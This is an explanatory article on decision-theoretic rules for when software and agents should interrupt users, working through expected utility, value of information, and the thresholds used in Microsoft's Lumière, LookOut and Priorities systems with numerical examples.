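# Decision-Theoretic Models of When a Computer System Should Interrupt Its User

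## The basic ideas: expected utility, value of information and the cost of interruption

A decision-theoretic model of interruption is a rule for deciding when a computer system should interrupt its user. The system estimates the benefit of interrupting, the time and focus it would take from the user, and the annoyance it would cause. It interrupts when the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. Researchers in human-computer interaction have worked on such rules since the 1990s, at first for help systems and email programs. The same problem now arises for agents, which are programs that use tools to act on a user's behalf and are now usually built on a language model.

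Suppose an agent is entering new delivery addresses into 400 customer records. At record 200, it finds that an hour ago it put one address under the wrong customer. The user is in a meeting. The agent could send a message at once, making the user's phone buzz. It could correct the record, finish the list and mention the mistake in its closing report, or correct the record and never mention it. The best choice depends on things the agent can only guess at, such as whether a parcel is about to leave for the wrong house and how much a buzzing phone would matter in this meeting.

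### Asking, telling and halting

People use the word "interrupt" for several different acts, and the models often don't distinguish between them. An agent asks when it lacks information the user has. For example, two customers share the surname Berg, and only the user knows which of them moved. An agent tells when it has information the user lacks, such as the fact that one Berg's record now holds the other's address. An agent halts when it stops working, whether or not it sends a message.

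A single dialog box can state the problem, request a decision and freeze everything until someone clicks, but an agent can also do each of these separately. It can queue its question about the Bergs and carry on with the other records. It can report the wrong address without needing a reply. It can also stop silently, which takes none of the user's attention until they come out of the meeting and find half the list undone.

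Research on mixed-initiative systems, in which either the user or the machine may start an action or a conversation, already had separate names for asking and telling. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gives the example of a flight-booking service that can ask which city the caller wants to fly to, and that lets the caller break in to add a side trip. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) describes several levels of such behaviour. In "unsolicited reporting", one party supplies information out of turn. The paper's example is a caller to a pizza service who, when asked for a size, answers that he would like sausage. A clarification subdialog is a side conversation the system opens when it has not understood something.

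That scheme does not include halting, perhaps because the machine in the pizza order does no work between utterances and so has nothing to stop. Horvitz's essay mentions pausing only as something a system does to find out more, which makes halting part of the cost of asking a question. An agent with 200 records still to edit has to decide separately whether to stop and whether to ask.

### Expected utility

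The models all rest on expected utility: the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

Here p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the system takes action *a*, and u(*o*) is the utility, a number that measures how good that outcome is for the user. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility.

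*Decision Analysis in Management Science*, a history of the field, traces the idea of expected utility back to Bernoulli in 1738. Insurance was one of the things that puzzled him. A householder who pays 300 a year to insure against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a house worth 200,000 is paying more than her expected loss of 200. The insurance is still worth buying if losing the house would hurt her more than a thousand times as much as losing the 300. Utility measures that hurt rather than the money. Models of interruption need a measure other than money because a minute of broken concentration has no market price.

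The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and sets out four challenges to it. Two of them are important for interruption. The first is that some goods may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Irritation and a misdirected parcel, for example, may not belong on one scale, but designers of interruption models put everything on one anyway, often in money. The second is that probabilities may also be imprecise. When a program puts the chance that its user wants help at 0.7, the figure comes from a trained model or from guesses, and any error in it affects every later step of the calculation.

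### The value of information

The value of information is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from learning a fact before deciding. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), developed the idea for sampling problems, where someone can either decide now or first take a sample at some cost. A system that asks its user a question is also gathering information before it decides, and the cost of doing so is the cost of interruption.

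Suppose an agent has to book a hotel. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting hotel A and 0.3 to the user wanting hotel B. A right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. If the agent books A without asking, the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it asks first, it books whichever hotel the user names and gets 10 either way. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 7 = 3, and the agent should ask when the cost of interrupting the user is less than 3.

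All of the gain from asking comes from the three cases in ten in which the user says B. In the other seven, the answer confirms the agent's guess, so the agent has interrupted the user only to make the same booking it would have made without asking.

The sum generalises easily. Write *p* for the probability that the agent's best guess is right, *R* for the value of a right booking, *W* for the value of a wrong one and *c* for the cost of the interruption. Asking pays when

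*c* < (1 − *p*) × (*R* − *W*)

The first factor on the right is the agent's doubt. The second is what is at stake, and it can change a great deal while the doubt stays where it was:

| Booking | Right | Wrong | Book A now | Ask first | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Ten times the stakes | 100 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Ordinary, but easy to change afterwards | 10 | 8 | 9.4 | 10 | 0.6 |

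The agent is equally unsure in every row, so a rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 80 per cent" would make it ask every time. If a question costs 5, only the expensive booking justifies one. Cheap cancellation, unlike high stakes, weakens the case for asking. When the user can correct a wrong booking for 2, there is hardly any reason to interrupt them.

Ronald Howard emphasized this point in "Information Value Theory" (1966). Claude Shannon's measure of information, which engineers had been using for almost two decades, depends only on probabilities, so the uncertainty about the hotel is about 0.88 bits whether the booking is worth 10 or 100. Howard objected that such a theory cannot capture how much an uncertainty matters to the person deciding.

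The figure of 3 also assumes that the user's answer is always right. Gross notes in *Value of Information*, a set of engineering lectures, that the value of perfect information is an upper bound, and that information is worth nothing if it would leave the decision unchanged. In the hotel case, if the user answers in a hurry and names the right hotel nine times in ten, following the answer yields 9, so asking is worth 2 rather than 3. If the accuracy drops to seven in ten, asking is worth nothing, because following the answer yields 7, the same as booking A without asking.

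Asking a question at a bad moment can both raise the cost of the question and lower its value. A person in a meeting, for example, will mind the interruption more and may well give a worse answer. The simple version of the model doesn't account for this, because it subtracts the cost of the question from the benefit of the answer as if the two were independent. Raiffa and Schlaifer devote part of their book to problems where the cost of sampling and the value of the final decision simply add up. That assumption is easier to make when sampling a batch of machine parts, which can't be interrupted at a bad moment.

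The hotel calculation also doesn't cover cases where the agent tells the user something. In the wrong-address case, the agent already has the fact, and the user makes the decisions that fact could improve, such as whether to hold back a parcel or ring a customer. If the user has no such decision to make before evening, then in this calculation a message at noon is worth no more than one at six.

### The dispute over agents and control

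Decision analysts had these tools by the mid-1960s. Designers of ordinary office software had little use for them while programs acted only when somebody clicked. By the 1990s, some researchers wanted programs to act unprompted, and others thought this was a bad idea. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents both positions in excerpts from two public debates.

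Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at things on the screen, sees the effect at once and can reverse it. He wanted users to be able to predict what a system would do, so that they would take responsibility for the result. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory thought the web had grown too large and changeable for anyone to manage by hand, so people would have to delegate to software agents that knew their habits and took the initiative. One of her group's programs, Letizia, looked ahead of the page a user was reading and pointed out links that matched their interests. Another showed earlier messages from the sender of the email on the screen.

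An audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits. Maes answered that she had kept to tasks where an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. In terms of the hotel example, she had chosen problems where *R* − *W* is small and a program can act on its guess without asking. Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off, quite possibly in the emergency when it would have helped. Maes's restriction is sensible, but an agent that edits customer records does not meet it.

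### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft Research began work in 1993 on a help system that would decide when to intervene. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers started by having Excel experts play the part of the system. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks, believing that an experimental help system was watching them, while the experts followed their screens from another room and typed advice.

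The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, though they were usually unsure of it. Users took even bad advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then read this as a sign that they had guessed right, so they sent more of the same advice. With practice, they offered advice less readily and hedged it with "if you are trying to do this". The cost of an interruption therefore included the risk of misleading the user as well as the time it took to read.

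The prototype that followed used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with probabilities attached to the links. It used evidence such as a sudden pause, a search through several menus or a run of undone actions to compute how likely the user was to need each of about 40 kinds of help and, separately, how likely the user was to want any help at that moment. When this second probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared. According to Horvitz's web page, *Lumiere Project*, the window did not take the keyboard focus, disappeared with a brief apology if the user ignored it, and had a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more".

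The slider is a neat way to let users indicate how much they value their attention without giving a number. But a threshold on probability alone has the same fault as the 80 per cent rule, because it treats a formatting tip and a warning about lost work alike. Horvitz and colleagues report experiments with using cost-benefit analysis to set the threshold. They had also looked at using value of information to decide when to ask users directly about their goals. The Excel prototype only monitored users' actions and read the questions they typed, without asking any of its own.

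In January 1997, a descendant of the Lumière prototype shipped in Microsoft Office 97 as the Office Assistant, the animated character that many people remember as a paper clip. It covered thousands of possible user goals in each application, far more than the prototype, but it kept no lasting user profile and considered only the most recent actions. It also left out the part of Lumière that decided when to interrupt. The Bayesian models ran only when the user asked for help. When the character appeared unasked to offer tips, it was following a fairly simple set of rules that the Office team had added. Horvitz writes that the researchers had feared the tips would distract people.

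He is not a neutral source, since he designed the part that Microsoft left out, but the 1998 paper confirms the omission. If he is right about the rules, the Assistant's reputation for pestering people is poor evidence against decision-theoretic interruption, because the product never used it. The Assistant provides no evidence in favour of the method either, and the Lumière paper describes a working prototype but reports no trial in which users got more done, or were less annoyed, with the threshold than without it.

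In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz takes neither side in the wider debate over interface agents. He argues that these agents guess badly at what users want, act at poor moments and take too little account of costs and benefits. He proposes that an agent act only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing, and that it count the cost of bothering the user before opening a dialogue. Horvitz developed these principles on LookOut, an email assistant that had to choose, for each message, whether to open the user's calendar, ask first or do nothing. Mutlu was still teaching the paper as the foundational framework for proactive systems in a University of Wisconsin course in spring 2026.

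## LookOut: choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing

LookOut was an add-on to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program, that helped people schedule meetings mentioned in their email. Without it, a user who read "lunch next Thursday?" had to open the calendar, find the day, and type in the time and subject. LookOut worked out the date from the text, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to edit or save. It calculated dates from the day the message was written, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message became today's date.

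Opening the calendar when a message isn't about scheduling annoys the user, so LookOut could also ask first, or do nothing and let the user click its icon for help. Horvitz describes a mode in which an animated character asked aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when LookOut estimated that the user probably wanted help, or when it detected a "hmm".

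LookOut could also notify the user unobtrusively. In manual mode it never acted unprompted, but users could set it to show a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in.

### Estimating what the user wants

LookOut got its probabilities from a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. The classifier was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. Horvitz's team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. For each new message, it estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar.

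LookOut kept learning from its user. If the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading a message, the program stored that message as a relevant example. Users could choose how often it retrained on what it had stored.

### The threshold for acting

Let *G* stand for the user wanting the service, *A* for LookOut acting and ¬ for "not". There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and LookOut either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utilities are

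EU(act) = *p* × u(*A*,*G*) + (1 − *p*) × u(*A*,¬*G*)

EU(do nothing) = *p* × u(¬*A*,*G*) + (1 − *p*) × u(¬*A*,¬*G*)

The threshold probability, *p*\*, is the value of *p* at which the two are equal. To find it, write *B* for the benefit of acting when the user wants it, u(*A*,*G*) − u(¬*A*,*G*), and *H* for the harm of acting when they don't, u(¬*A*,¬*G*) − u(*A*,¬*G*). Setting the two lines equal and rearranging gives *p* × *B* = (1 − *p*) × *H*, so

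*p*\* = *H* / (*B* + *H*)

In an example with invented numbers, acting is worth 1.0 if the user wants it and 0.2 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants action and 0.9 if not. Then *B* is 0.6, *H* is 0.7 and *p*\* is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. LookOut should open the calendar only when the probability that the user wants it is above *p*\*.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. Someone who sets it at 0.8 is implying that an unwanted calendar hurts four times as much as a wanted one helps, even if they have never thought about utilities. Users can therefore adjust the system without filling in a table of numbers. LookOut let them either set the thresholds directly or enter their own utilities, from which the program calculated new thresholds.

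Doctors had the same formula before software designers did. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes it as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*) and credits it to Pauker and Kassirer. Here the action is treatment, and *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor who can order a test before deciding, much as LookOut can ask the user a question before acting. It derives one threshold between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating without a test.

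### Adding the question

Asking has two utilities of its own: u(*D*,*G*) if the user wants the service and u(*D*,¬*G*) if they don't, where *D* stands for dialogue. Asking someone who wants the calendar is usually a little worse than just opening it, since they have to answer first. Asking someone who doesn't want it is usually much better than opening it anyway. In the illustration, let asking be worth 0.85 and 0.7:

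| Option | Wanted | Not wanted | Expected utility at *p* = 0.2 | At *p* = 0.5 | At *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.80** | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.73 | **0.78** | 0.84 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.60 | **0.92** |

Each option is best somewhere. The threshold between doing nothing and asking comes from setting those two expected utilities equal:

0.9 − 0.5*p* = 0.7 + 0.15*p*, so *p* = 0.2 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31

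The threshold between asking and acting comes from the same step with the other pair:

0.7 + 0.15*p* = 0.2 + 0.8*p*, so *p* = 0.5 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77

LookOut would do nothing below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.77, and act above 0.77. The old threshold of 0.54 no longer affects the choice, because at that point asking is better than either acting or doing nothing.

The values assigned to asking include a penalty for interruption. If the user always answers correctly and LookOut then does as they say, the outcome is worth 1.0 for a user who wants the calendar and 0.9 for one who doesn't. Asking is worth only 0.85 and 0.7, so the question itself must reduce the value by 0.15 for the first user and 0.2 for the second. If asking were worth a further 0.15 less to both users, it would never be better than both acting and doing nothing, and LookOut would be back to a single threshold at 0.54.

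### A busier user

The thresholds move when the user's situation changes. Horvitz's example is someone concentrating hard on another task, for whom an unwanted calendar is worse than usual. He also considers someone in a rush, who loses more when LookOut fails to offer help they want. In the illustrative figures, these changes have the following effects:

| Situation | Change in utility | Do nothing below | Act above |
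|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | None | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Concentrating: unwanted action is worse | u(*A*,¬*G*) falls from 0.2 to 0 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Concentrating: unwanted questions are worse too | u(*D*,¬*G*) also falls, from 0.7 to 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| In a rush: missing a wanted service is worse | u(¬*A*,*G*) falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

If designers increase only the penalty for unwanted actions when a user is busy, as in the second row, the system asks that user *more* questions, because it now asks in some cases where it would have acted. The third row corrects this by also counting the question as an interruption. LookOut then does nothing until the probability reaches 0.47. The lower threshold can move up or down, depending on whether a busy user is occupied with something else or in a hurry to arrange this meeting.

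### When to make the offer

Even a user who wants the calendar has to read the message first. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up LookOut themselves. The delay followed an S-shaped curve as message length increased. It was short for brief messages, rose through the middle range and then levelled off. Horvitz plots one user's data, in which the messages run to about 2,500 bytes (a few hundred words) and the delays stay below ten seconds.

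LookOut used a default delay based on these studies. It could also fit a curve to its user's habits, or wait for a fixed time that the user chose. Horvitz notes that a designer could instead make the utilities depend on time, so that acting two seconds after a long message opens would have lower utility than acting after eight.

The data are limited, and they measure when people opened the calendar, which may differ from when they would welcome an offer. Someone halfway through a message might be glad to find the calendar already open or might lose their place, and the recordings don't show which.

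### Making wrong guesses cheap

Several of Horvitz's twelve principles describe the calculation or the timing model in words. Others say that the system should offer real value over doing the job by hand, behave politely, remember recent interactions, and keep learning. The three most useful for the problem of interruption concern what happens when the system is wrong.

Designers can minimise the harm from poor guesses, for example by letting an ignored question time out, and can make the service easy to start or stop directly. Both changes alter the utilities and therefore how often the system should interrupt. If users could dismiss an unwanted calendar with one keystroke, the value of that outcome might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. LookOut should then act when the probability that the user wants the calendar is above 0.40, instead of 0.77, and would hardly ever need to ask.

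Making the service easy to start has the opposite effect. If clicking the icon is quick enough to raise the utility of doing nothing from 0.4 to, say, 0.7 for a user who wants the service, LookOut shouldn't even ask until the probability that the user wants it reaches 0.57.

The third of these principles is to do less, but do it correctly, when the system is unsure. If LookOut could not identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week or month and left the rest to the user. Suppose a draft appointment is worth 1.0 if it is on the right day and 0.3 if it is on the wrong one, since the user has to undo it, while a view of the whole week is worth 0.8 either way. The draft is better only if LookOut is more than about 71 per cent sure of the day. Otherwise LookOut should show the week, which saves the user most of the work without asking a question.

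### Where the numbers come from

This arithmetic assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the user wants the calendar for about 70 per cent of the messages to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.7. That is doubtful for LookOut, because half of the messages in its training set were about scheduling, and few people's inboxes are like that.

If only one message in ten calls for the calendar, a classifier calibrated on the balanced set will overestimate the probability that a message does. By Bayes' rule, an output of 0.77 would correspond to a true probability of about 0.27. LookOut would open the calendar when, on the illustrative utilities, it should do nothing. Horvitz does not report a correction for this or any test of calibration, although retraining on the user's own mail should have reduced the problem over time.

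The formula also treats probabilities and utilities as independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this fails in medicine when the same events define both the disease and the harm that treatment should prevent, so doctors count those events twice. LookOut has a milder version of this problem. A vaguely worded message makes it less likely that the user wants an appointment, but it also makes LookOut more likely to pick the wrong day, which lowers the value of acting even if the user does want one. A fixed set of utilities can't represent both effects.

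The utilities are even harder to check. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested designers' intuitions about them with a program much like LookOut. It ran in an imitation of Outlook and highlighted sentences that looked like meeting requests. Clicking a highlight brought up a shortcut to the calendar. They recruited 400 people on a crowdworking platform to deal with 20 emails each, and analysed the 325 who passed their attention checks.

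Everyone used a program that was right about ten of the emails and wrong about the other ten. For some people it made eight false alarms and missed two requests, and for the rest it made two false alarms and missed eight. People preferred the version that missed fewer requests. They gave it an average acceptance score of 5.65 out of 7, against 5.12 for the other, and thought it was right about 71 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent. The researchers had expected people to prefer fewer false alarms, which they describe as a general belief among practitioners.

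Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this was because a stray highlight is easy to ignore, while a missed request means reading more carefully and scheduling the meeting by hand. In Horvitz's terms, *H* was small and *B* was large, so the threshold should have been low. The result fits the formula well, but it also suggests that the formula's inputs are hard to guess. A highlight is far less intrusive than a talking character, so the same people might well have wanted fewer false alarms from LookOut.

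One answer is to let users set the threshold, and the same experiment offers some evidence on this. Among people who got the version with many misses, those who had first seen a slider for adjusting the threshold lost less of their initial acceptance than those who hadn't. But the two groups had only 18 and 23 people. They also all worked with the mix of errors the researchers had assigned, so the benefit may have come from feeling in control rather than from a better threshold.

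### Did it help anyone?

Horvitz's paper supports its method with reasoning and a working program, LookOut, which he demonstrated in a Microsoft television commercial in 1998. The paper reports no controlled trial. It does not compare people using LookOut with people using ordinary Outlook, or the utility-based thresholds with a simple rule such as "open the calendar whenever a message contains a date".

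Later research supports the principles more than the calculation. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which Horvitz co-wrote, gives designers 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to principles in his earlier paper. The researchers tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant by having 49 design practitioners look for examples of them in 20 popular products.

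Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, asked 1,300 people to compare fictional products that followed or broke each guideline. Following the guidelines had measurable effects on how people rated the products, although some participants preferred the product that broke the guideline, most often because they worried about privacy and trust. Participants judged written descriptions rather than programs that interrupted them while they were working.

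### One decision at a time

LookOut's model treats each message as a separate decision, so it assigns the same utility to a fourth unwanted question in one morning as to the first, though the fourth would surely annoy the user more. It also gives "do nothing" a fixed value, as if that choice were final. If LookOut waited a few seconds, the user might start to type "Thursday works", which would make their goal much clearer. The timing model delays the offer, but it doesn't account for the information LookOut might gain in the meantime.

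*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the comparison to language-model agents and treats silence as a chance to keep observing. It also bars an agent from acting on the outside world without authorisation, no matter how high the expected utility. LookOut didn't need such a rule because it only drafted appointments, which the user then had to save.

Waiting can also do harm. A draft appointment is almost as useful if it appears a minute late, but a message saying that today's meeting has moved forward an hour may be useless by then. Horvitz's group tried to estimate the loss from that kind of delay in another email system, Priorities.

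## Priorities: weighing the value of an alert against its cost

Priorities was a family of experimental email programs that estimated how urgent each incoming message was and used the estimate to decide whether to alert the user. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel of Microsoft Research set out the mathematics behind it in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999). Whereas LookOut had to guess what its user wanted, Priorities had to decide whether to tell its user about a new message they didn't yet know about. The user would eventually see the message anyway, so an alert could only make that happen sooner.

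### The expected cost of alerting

The cost of an alert depends on its form and on what the user is doing. A window that covers the middle of a document until the user closes it is worse than one that fades by itself. Horvitz and colleagues combine the distraction and the covered screen into a single cost, Cᵃ(*A*, *F*), for alert *A* when the user's attention is in state *F*. These states include focused writing, browsing documents, casual conversation, meetings and travel.

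The program can't observe these states directly. It uses a Bayesian network to estimate their probabilities from the user's calendar, the time of day, activity on the keyboard and mouse, and sounds in the office. The expected cost of alerting is then

ECA = Σ Cᵃ(*A*, *Fⱼ*) × p(*Fⱼ* | *Eᵃ*)

where *Eᵃ* is the evidence about the user's attention. The paper gives no prices, so the figures here are invented:

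| State of attention | Probability | Cost of an alert | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused writing | 0.3 | $5.00 | $1.50 |
| Browsing documents | 0.5 | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| Casual conversation | 0.2 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Expected cost | | | **$2.00** |

The program uses an average cost of $2.00 because it can't determine whether an alert will cost this user much more or much less.

### The expected cost of delay

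The general definition of the cost of delay compares the best thing the user could do now with the best thing they could do later:

ECDA = max Σ u(*A*, *Hⱼ*, *t₀*) p(*Hⱼ* | *E*) − max Σ u(*A*, *Hⱼ*, *t*) p(*Hⱼ* | *E*)

In this formula *A* is an action by the user, *H* is a state of the world, *t₀* is the moment the message arrives and *t* is the moment the user acts. Each "max" picks the action with the highest expected utility at that time. Horvitz had already applied the idea in emergency medicine, where a treatment may work less well if given an hour later. Similarly, a user who reads an email about a rival bid for a contract after the bidding closes may have no useful reply.

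To use this definition directly, Priorities would have needed to know what its user might do about every message. Horvitz and colleagues replaced the actions with a rate of loss. They sort messages into classes of urgency and give each class a fixed cost per minute of delay. Because the program is unsure which class a message belongs to, it weights each rate by the probability of that class. They call the result the expected criticality of the message:

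EC = Σ Cᵈ(*Hᵢ*) × p(*Hᵢ* | *Eᵈ*)

Here Cᵈ(*Hᵢ*) is the rate of loss for class *i*, and *Eᵈ* is the evidence in the message. Multiplying EC by the length of the delay gives the expected cost of delayed review.

Suppose a message is urgent with probability 0.2. Each minute of delay costs the user 50 cents if the message is urgent and 1 cent if it is not. The expected loss is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8 cents per minute. Although the message is probably not urgent, 10 of those 10.8 cents come from the possibility that it is.

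### The inspection interval

People check their email without prompting, and Horvitz and colleagues call the time between these checks the inspection interval, *I*. A user who last looked at 9:00 and has an inspection interval of 35 minutes will look again at 9:35. If a message arrives at 9:10 and the program is considering an alert at 9:15, the relevant delay is the 20 minutes from 9:15 to 9:35, because an alert cannot recover the five minutes since the message arrived.

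The value of an alert is the loss avoided because the user learns something now instead of when they would have found it themselves. The paper writes this as one expected cost of delay minus another, but the time already lost appears in both and cancels, leaving

EVTA = EC × (expected time until the user next looks)

In the example this is 10.8 cents × 20, or $2.16.

Horvitz, Hovel and colleagues (2011), in the patent *Priorities generation and management*, describe a simpler rule that alerts the user once the loss from an unread message passes a tolerable limit. They also describe a policy that compares the loss from not reading a message with the cost of an alert, but point out that this comparison may be inaccurate because the user will often read the message later anyway. For example, a message that has waited half an hour at 10.8 cents per minute has already cost $3.24, but if the user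 will open the inbox in one minute, an alert saves only about 11 cents.

The program also has to revise its forecast as time passes. Suppose half of a user's inspection intervals last 5 minutes and half last 35. If the user last looked 15 minutes ago, the current interval must be a long one, with 20 minutes left. A program that kept using the 20-minute average would expect only 5 more minutes and undervalue the alert. The 1999 formula doesn't show this revision, but later versions of Priorities made a similar one for people away from their desks. Horvitz, Koch and colleagues describe in *Coordinate* (2002) how the program forecast a user's return from how long they had already been away, the time of day, the day of the week and the calendar.

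With a constant rate of loss, only the average wait matters, but this is not true when there is a deadline. Suppose a message says that a meeting has moved, and the user will lose $6 unless they set off within 15 minutes. The alert is worth nothing if they would look in 10 minutes anyway, and the full $6 if they would look in 20. If they are equally likely to look in 5 minutes or in 35, it is worth $3, even though the average wait is still 20 minutes. The patent covers such cases with a loss curve that climbs steeply until the time of a meeting and then drops, because the user can do little once they have missed it.

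### The net value of an alert

The net value of an alert is its value minus its expected cost:

NEVA = EVTA − ECA

The system should send the alert when this is positive. In the running example the net value is $2.16 − $2.00, or 16 cents, so the program sends it. The decision changes easily:

| Situation | Value of the alert | Cost | Net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User would look in 20 minutes | $2.16 | $2.00 | +$0.16 | Send |
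| User would look in 10 minutes | $1.08 | $2.00 | −$0.92 | Don't send |
| Probability of urgency is 0.18, not 0.20 | $1.96 | $2.00 | −$0.04 | Don't send |
| Alert goes by text message, at 20 cents | $2.16 | $2.20 | −$0.04 | Don't send |

The last row includes a transmission cost, which Horvitz and colleagues subtract in the patent but not in the 1999 paper. At 10.8 cents per minute, an interruption that costs $2.00 is worthwhile only if the user would otherwise take more than about 18.5 minutes to look.

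A small error in the probability of urgency can reverse the decision but does little harm, because the choice in the third row is worth only 4 cents either way. Large errors matter more, and so do errors about what the user is doing. If the program knew which of the three states of attention the user was in, it would send the alert during browsing or conversation and hold it during focused writing. On these figures, with the same 20-minute wait in every state, the expected net value would rise from 16 cents to about $1.01. That gain of 85 cents on one message from better sensing helps to explain why the researchers wanted to listen for voices in the office.

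If the program decides not to alert the user now, it may still do so later, because it keeps recalculating and the user may finish writing or take longer than expected to check their email. If nothing else changes, though, the case for an alert weakens every minute, because the user is closer to checking anyway. The group later worked on how long a system should wait for a better moment.

### Several messages in one alert

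Three messages may each be too minor to justify an alert but worth one together. Horvitz and colleagues add up the values of the separate messages and subtract the cost of a single alert that describes all *n* of them:

NEVA = Σ EVTA(*Mᵢ*, *t*) − ECA(*n*)

ECA(*n*) increases with *n* because a longer alert takes more effort to read. Suppose three messages are worth 90 cents each, and an alert costs $2.00 for one message but $2.40 for three. Sending any one of them alone would lose $1.10, but sending all three in one alert would gain 30 cents because the user is interrupted only once.

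This sum assumes that the value of hearing about one message doesn't depend on hearing about the others. The researchers warn that this can overstate the value of a bundle, since messages that arrive one after another often concern the same thing. If the three messages are a request to move lunch, a reply suggesting one o'clock and a reply agreeing, most of the benefit comes from learning the new time. The bundle might be worth $1.20 instead of $2.70, and sending it would then lose $1.20. The error is most likely when many messages come from one discussion, which is also when a program has the most messages to bundle.

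Messages can also be worth more together than apart, such as a request for a signature and a second message with the contract attached. The formula doesn't account for this either, so it underestimates their combined value, though the paper discusses only the overestimate.

### How often people look

The inspection interval strongly affects the result, and it may be very short for office workers. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), in *Notifications and Awareness*, recorded how 20 Microsoft employees used their computers for two weeks and had them switch off Outlook's notifications for the second. Without notifications, people still went to Outlook an average of 19.3 times an hour, or about once every three minutes. If those visits were evenly spaced, a new message would wait about a minute and a half on average, and the alert in the running example would be worth about 17 cents.

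However, people don't space their visits evenly. One participant reported realising several times that they hadn't read any mail for hours, and a message that arrives early in such a gap may badly need an alert. The count also includes visits to Outlook's calendar and task list. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular message will wait, and a program does better to use what the user is doing to predict when they will next check their mail.

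The experiment also showed that the inspection interval depends on the alerts. When the notifications stopped, 12 people went to Outlook less often and 8 went more often. Some of those 8 were presumably checking for information the notifications would have given them. The formula treats the interval as a property of the user, but a system that changes its alerting policy may also change the interval.

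In *OMM* (2005), an article by Rob Knies for Microsoft Research, Horvitz recalls a trip to Stanford during which Priorities sent nothing to his mobile device. He wondered whether nothing was urgent enough, then called home and learned that a windstorm had cut the power to the server. People who trust a system to alert them have less reason to check for themselves, so each alert is more valuable and a failed one does more harm. Silence from such a system suggests that nothing is urgent, but the user can't easily tell whether the system has stopped working.

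People also don't always read a message as soon as they are alerted to it, although the model assumes they do. In the 2010 study, four participants never switched to Outlook within a minute of a notification, and the other 16 did so after about a quarter of their notifications. The other notifications may still have been useful. Participants said they could often tell from the sender and subject whether a message could wait, and 17 of the 18 who answered the final survey wanted their notifications back. They partly valued the reassurance that nothing important had come in, which a formula based on loss per minute doesn't include.

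### Judging urgency

Priorities estimated urgency with a support vector machine, the same kind of classifier that LookOut used. The researchers gave it clues they thought would help, such as whether the sender was the user's manager, whether the user was the only recipient, and whether the text contained a question or a phrase like "as soon as possible". They also included verb tense, since "can we meet" is more likely to need a quick answer than "we met".

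Horvitz and colleagues trained one classifier on about 1,500 messages, split roughly equally between high and low priority. They tested it on 250 high-priority and 250 low-priority messages that a user had picked from a large inbox. They plotted how often it misclassified each kind at different thresholds, and their later papers describe its performance as very good. But if the user picked clear examples of each kind, the test left out the doubtful messages, for which a careful calculation is most useful.

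The equal split causes the same problem here as in LookOut. If only one message in ten is urgent, an output of 0.2 would correspond to a true probability of about 0.03. The alert in the running example would then be worth about 46 cents, and sending it would lose $1.54. This error is large enough to matter, and the paper reports no correction for it.

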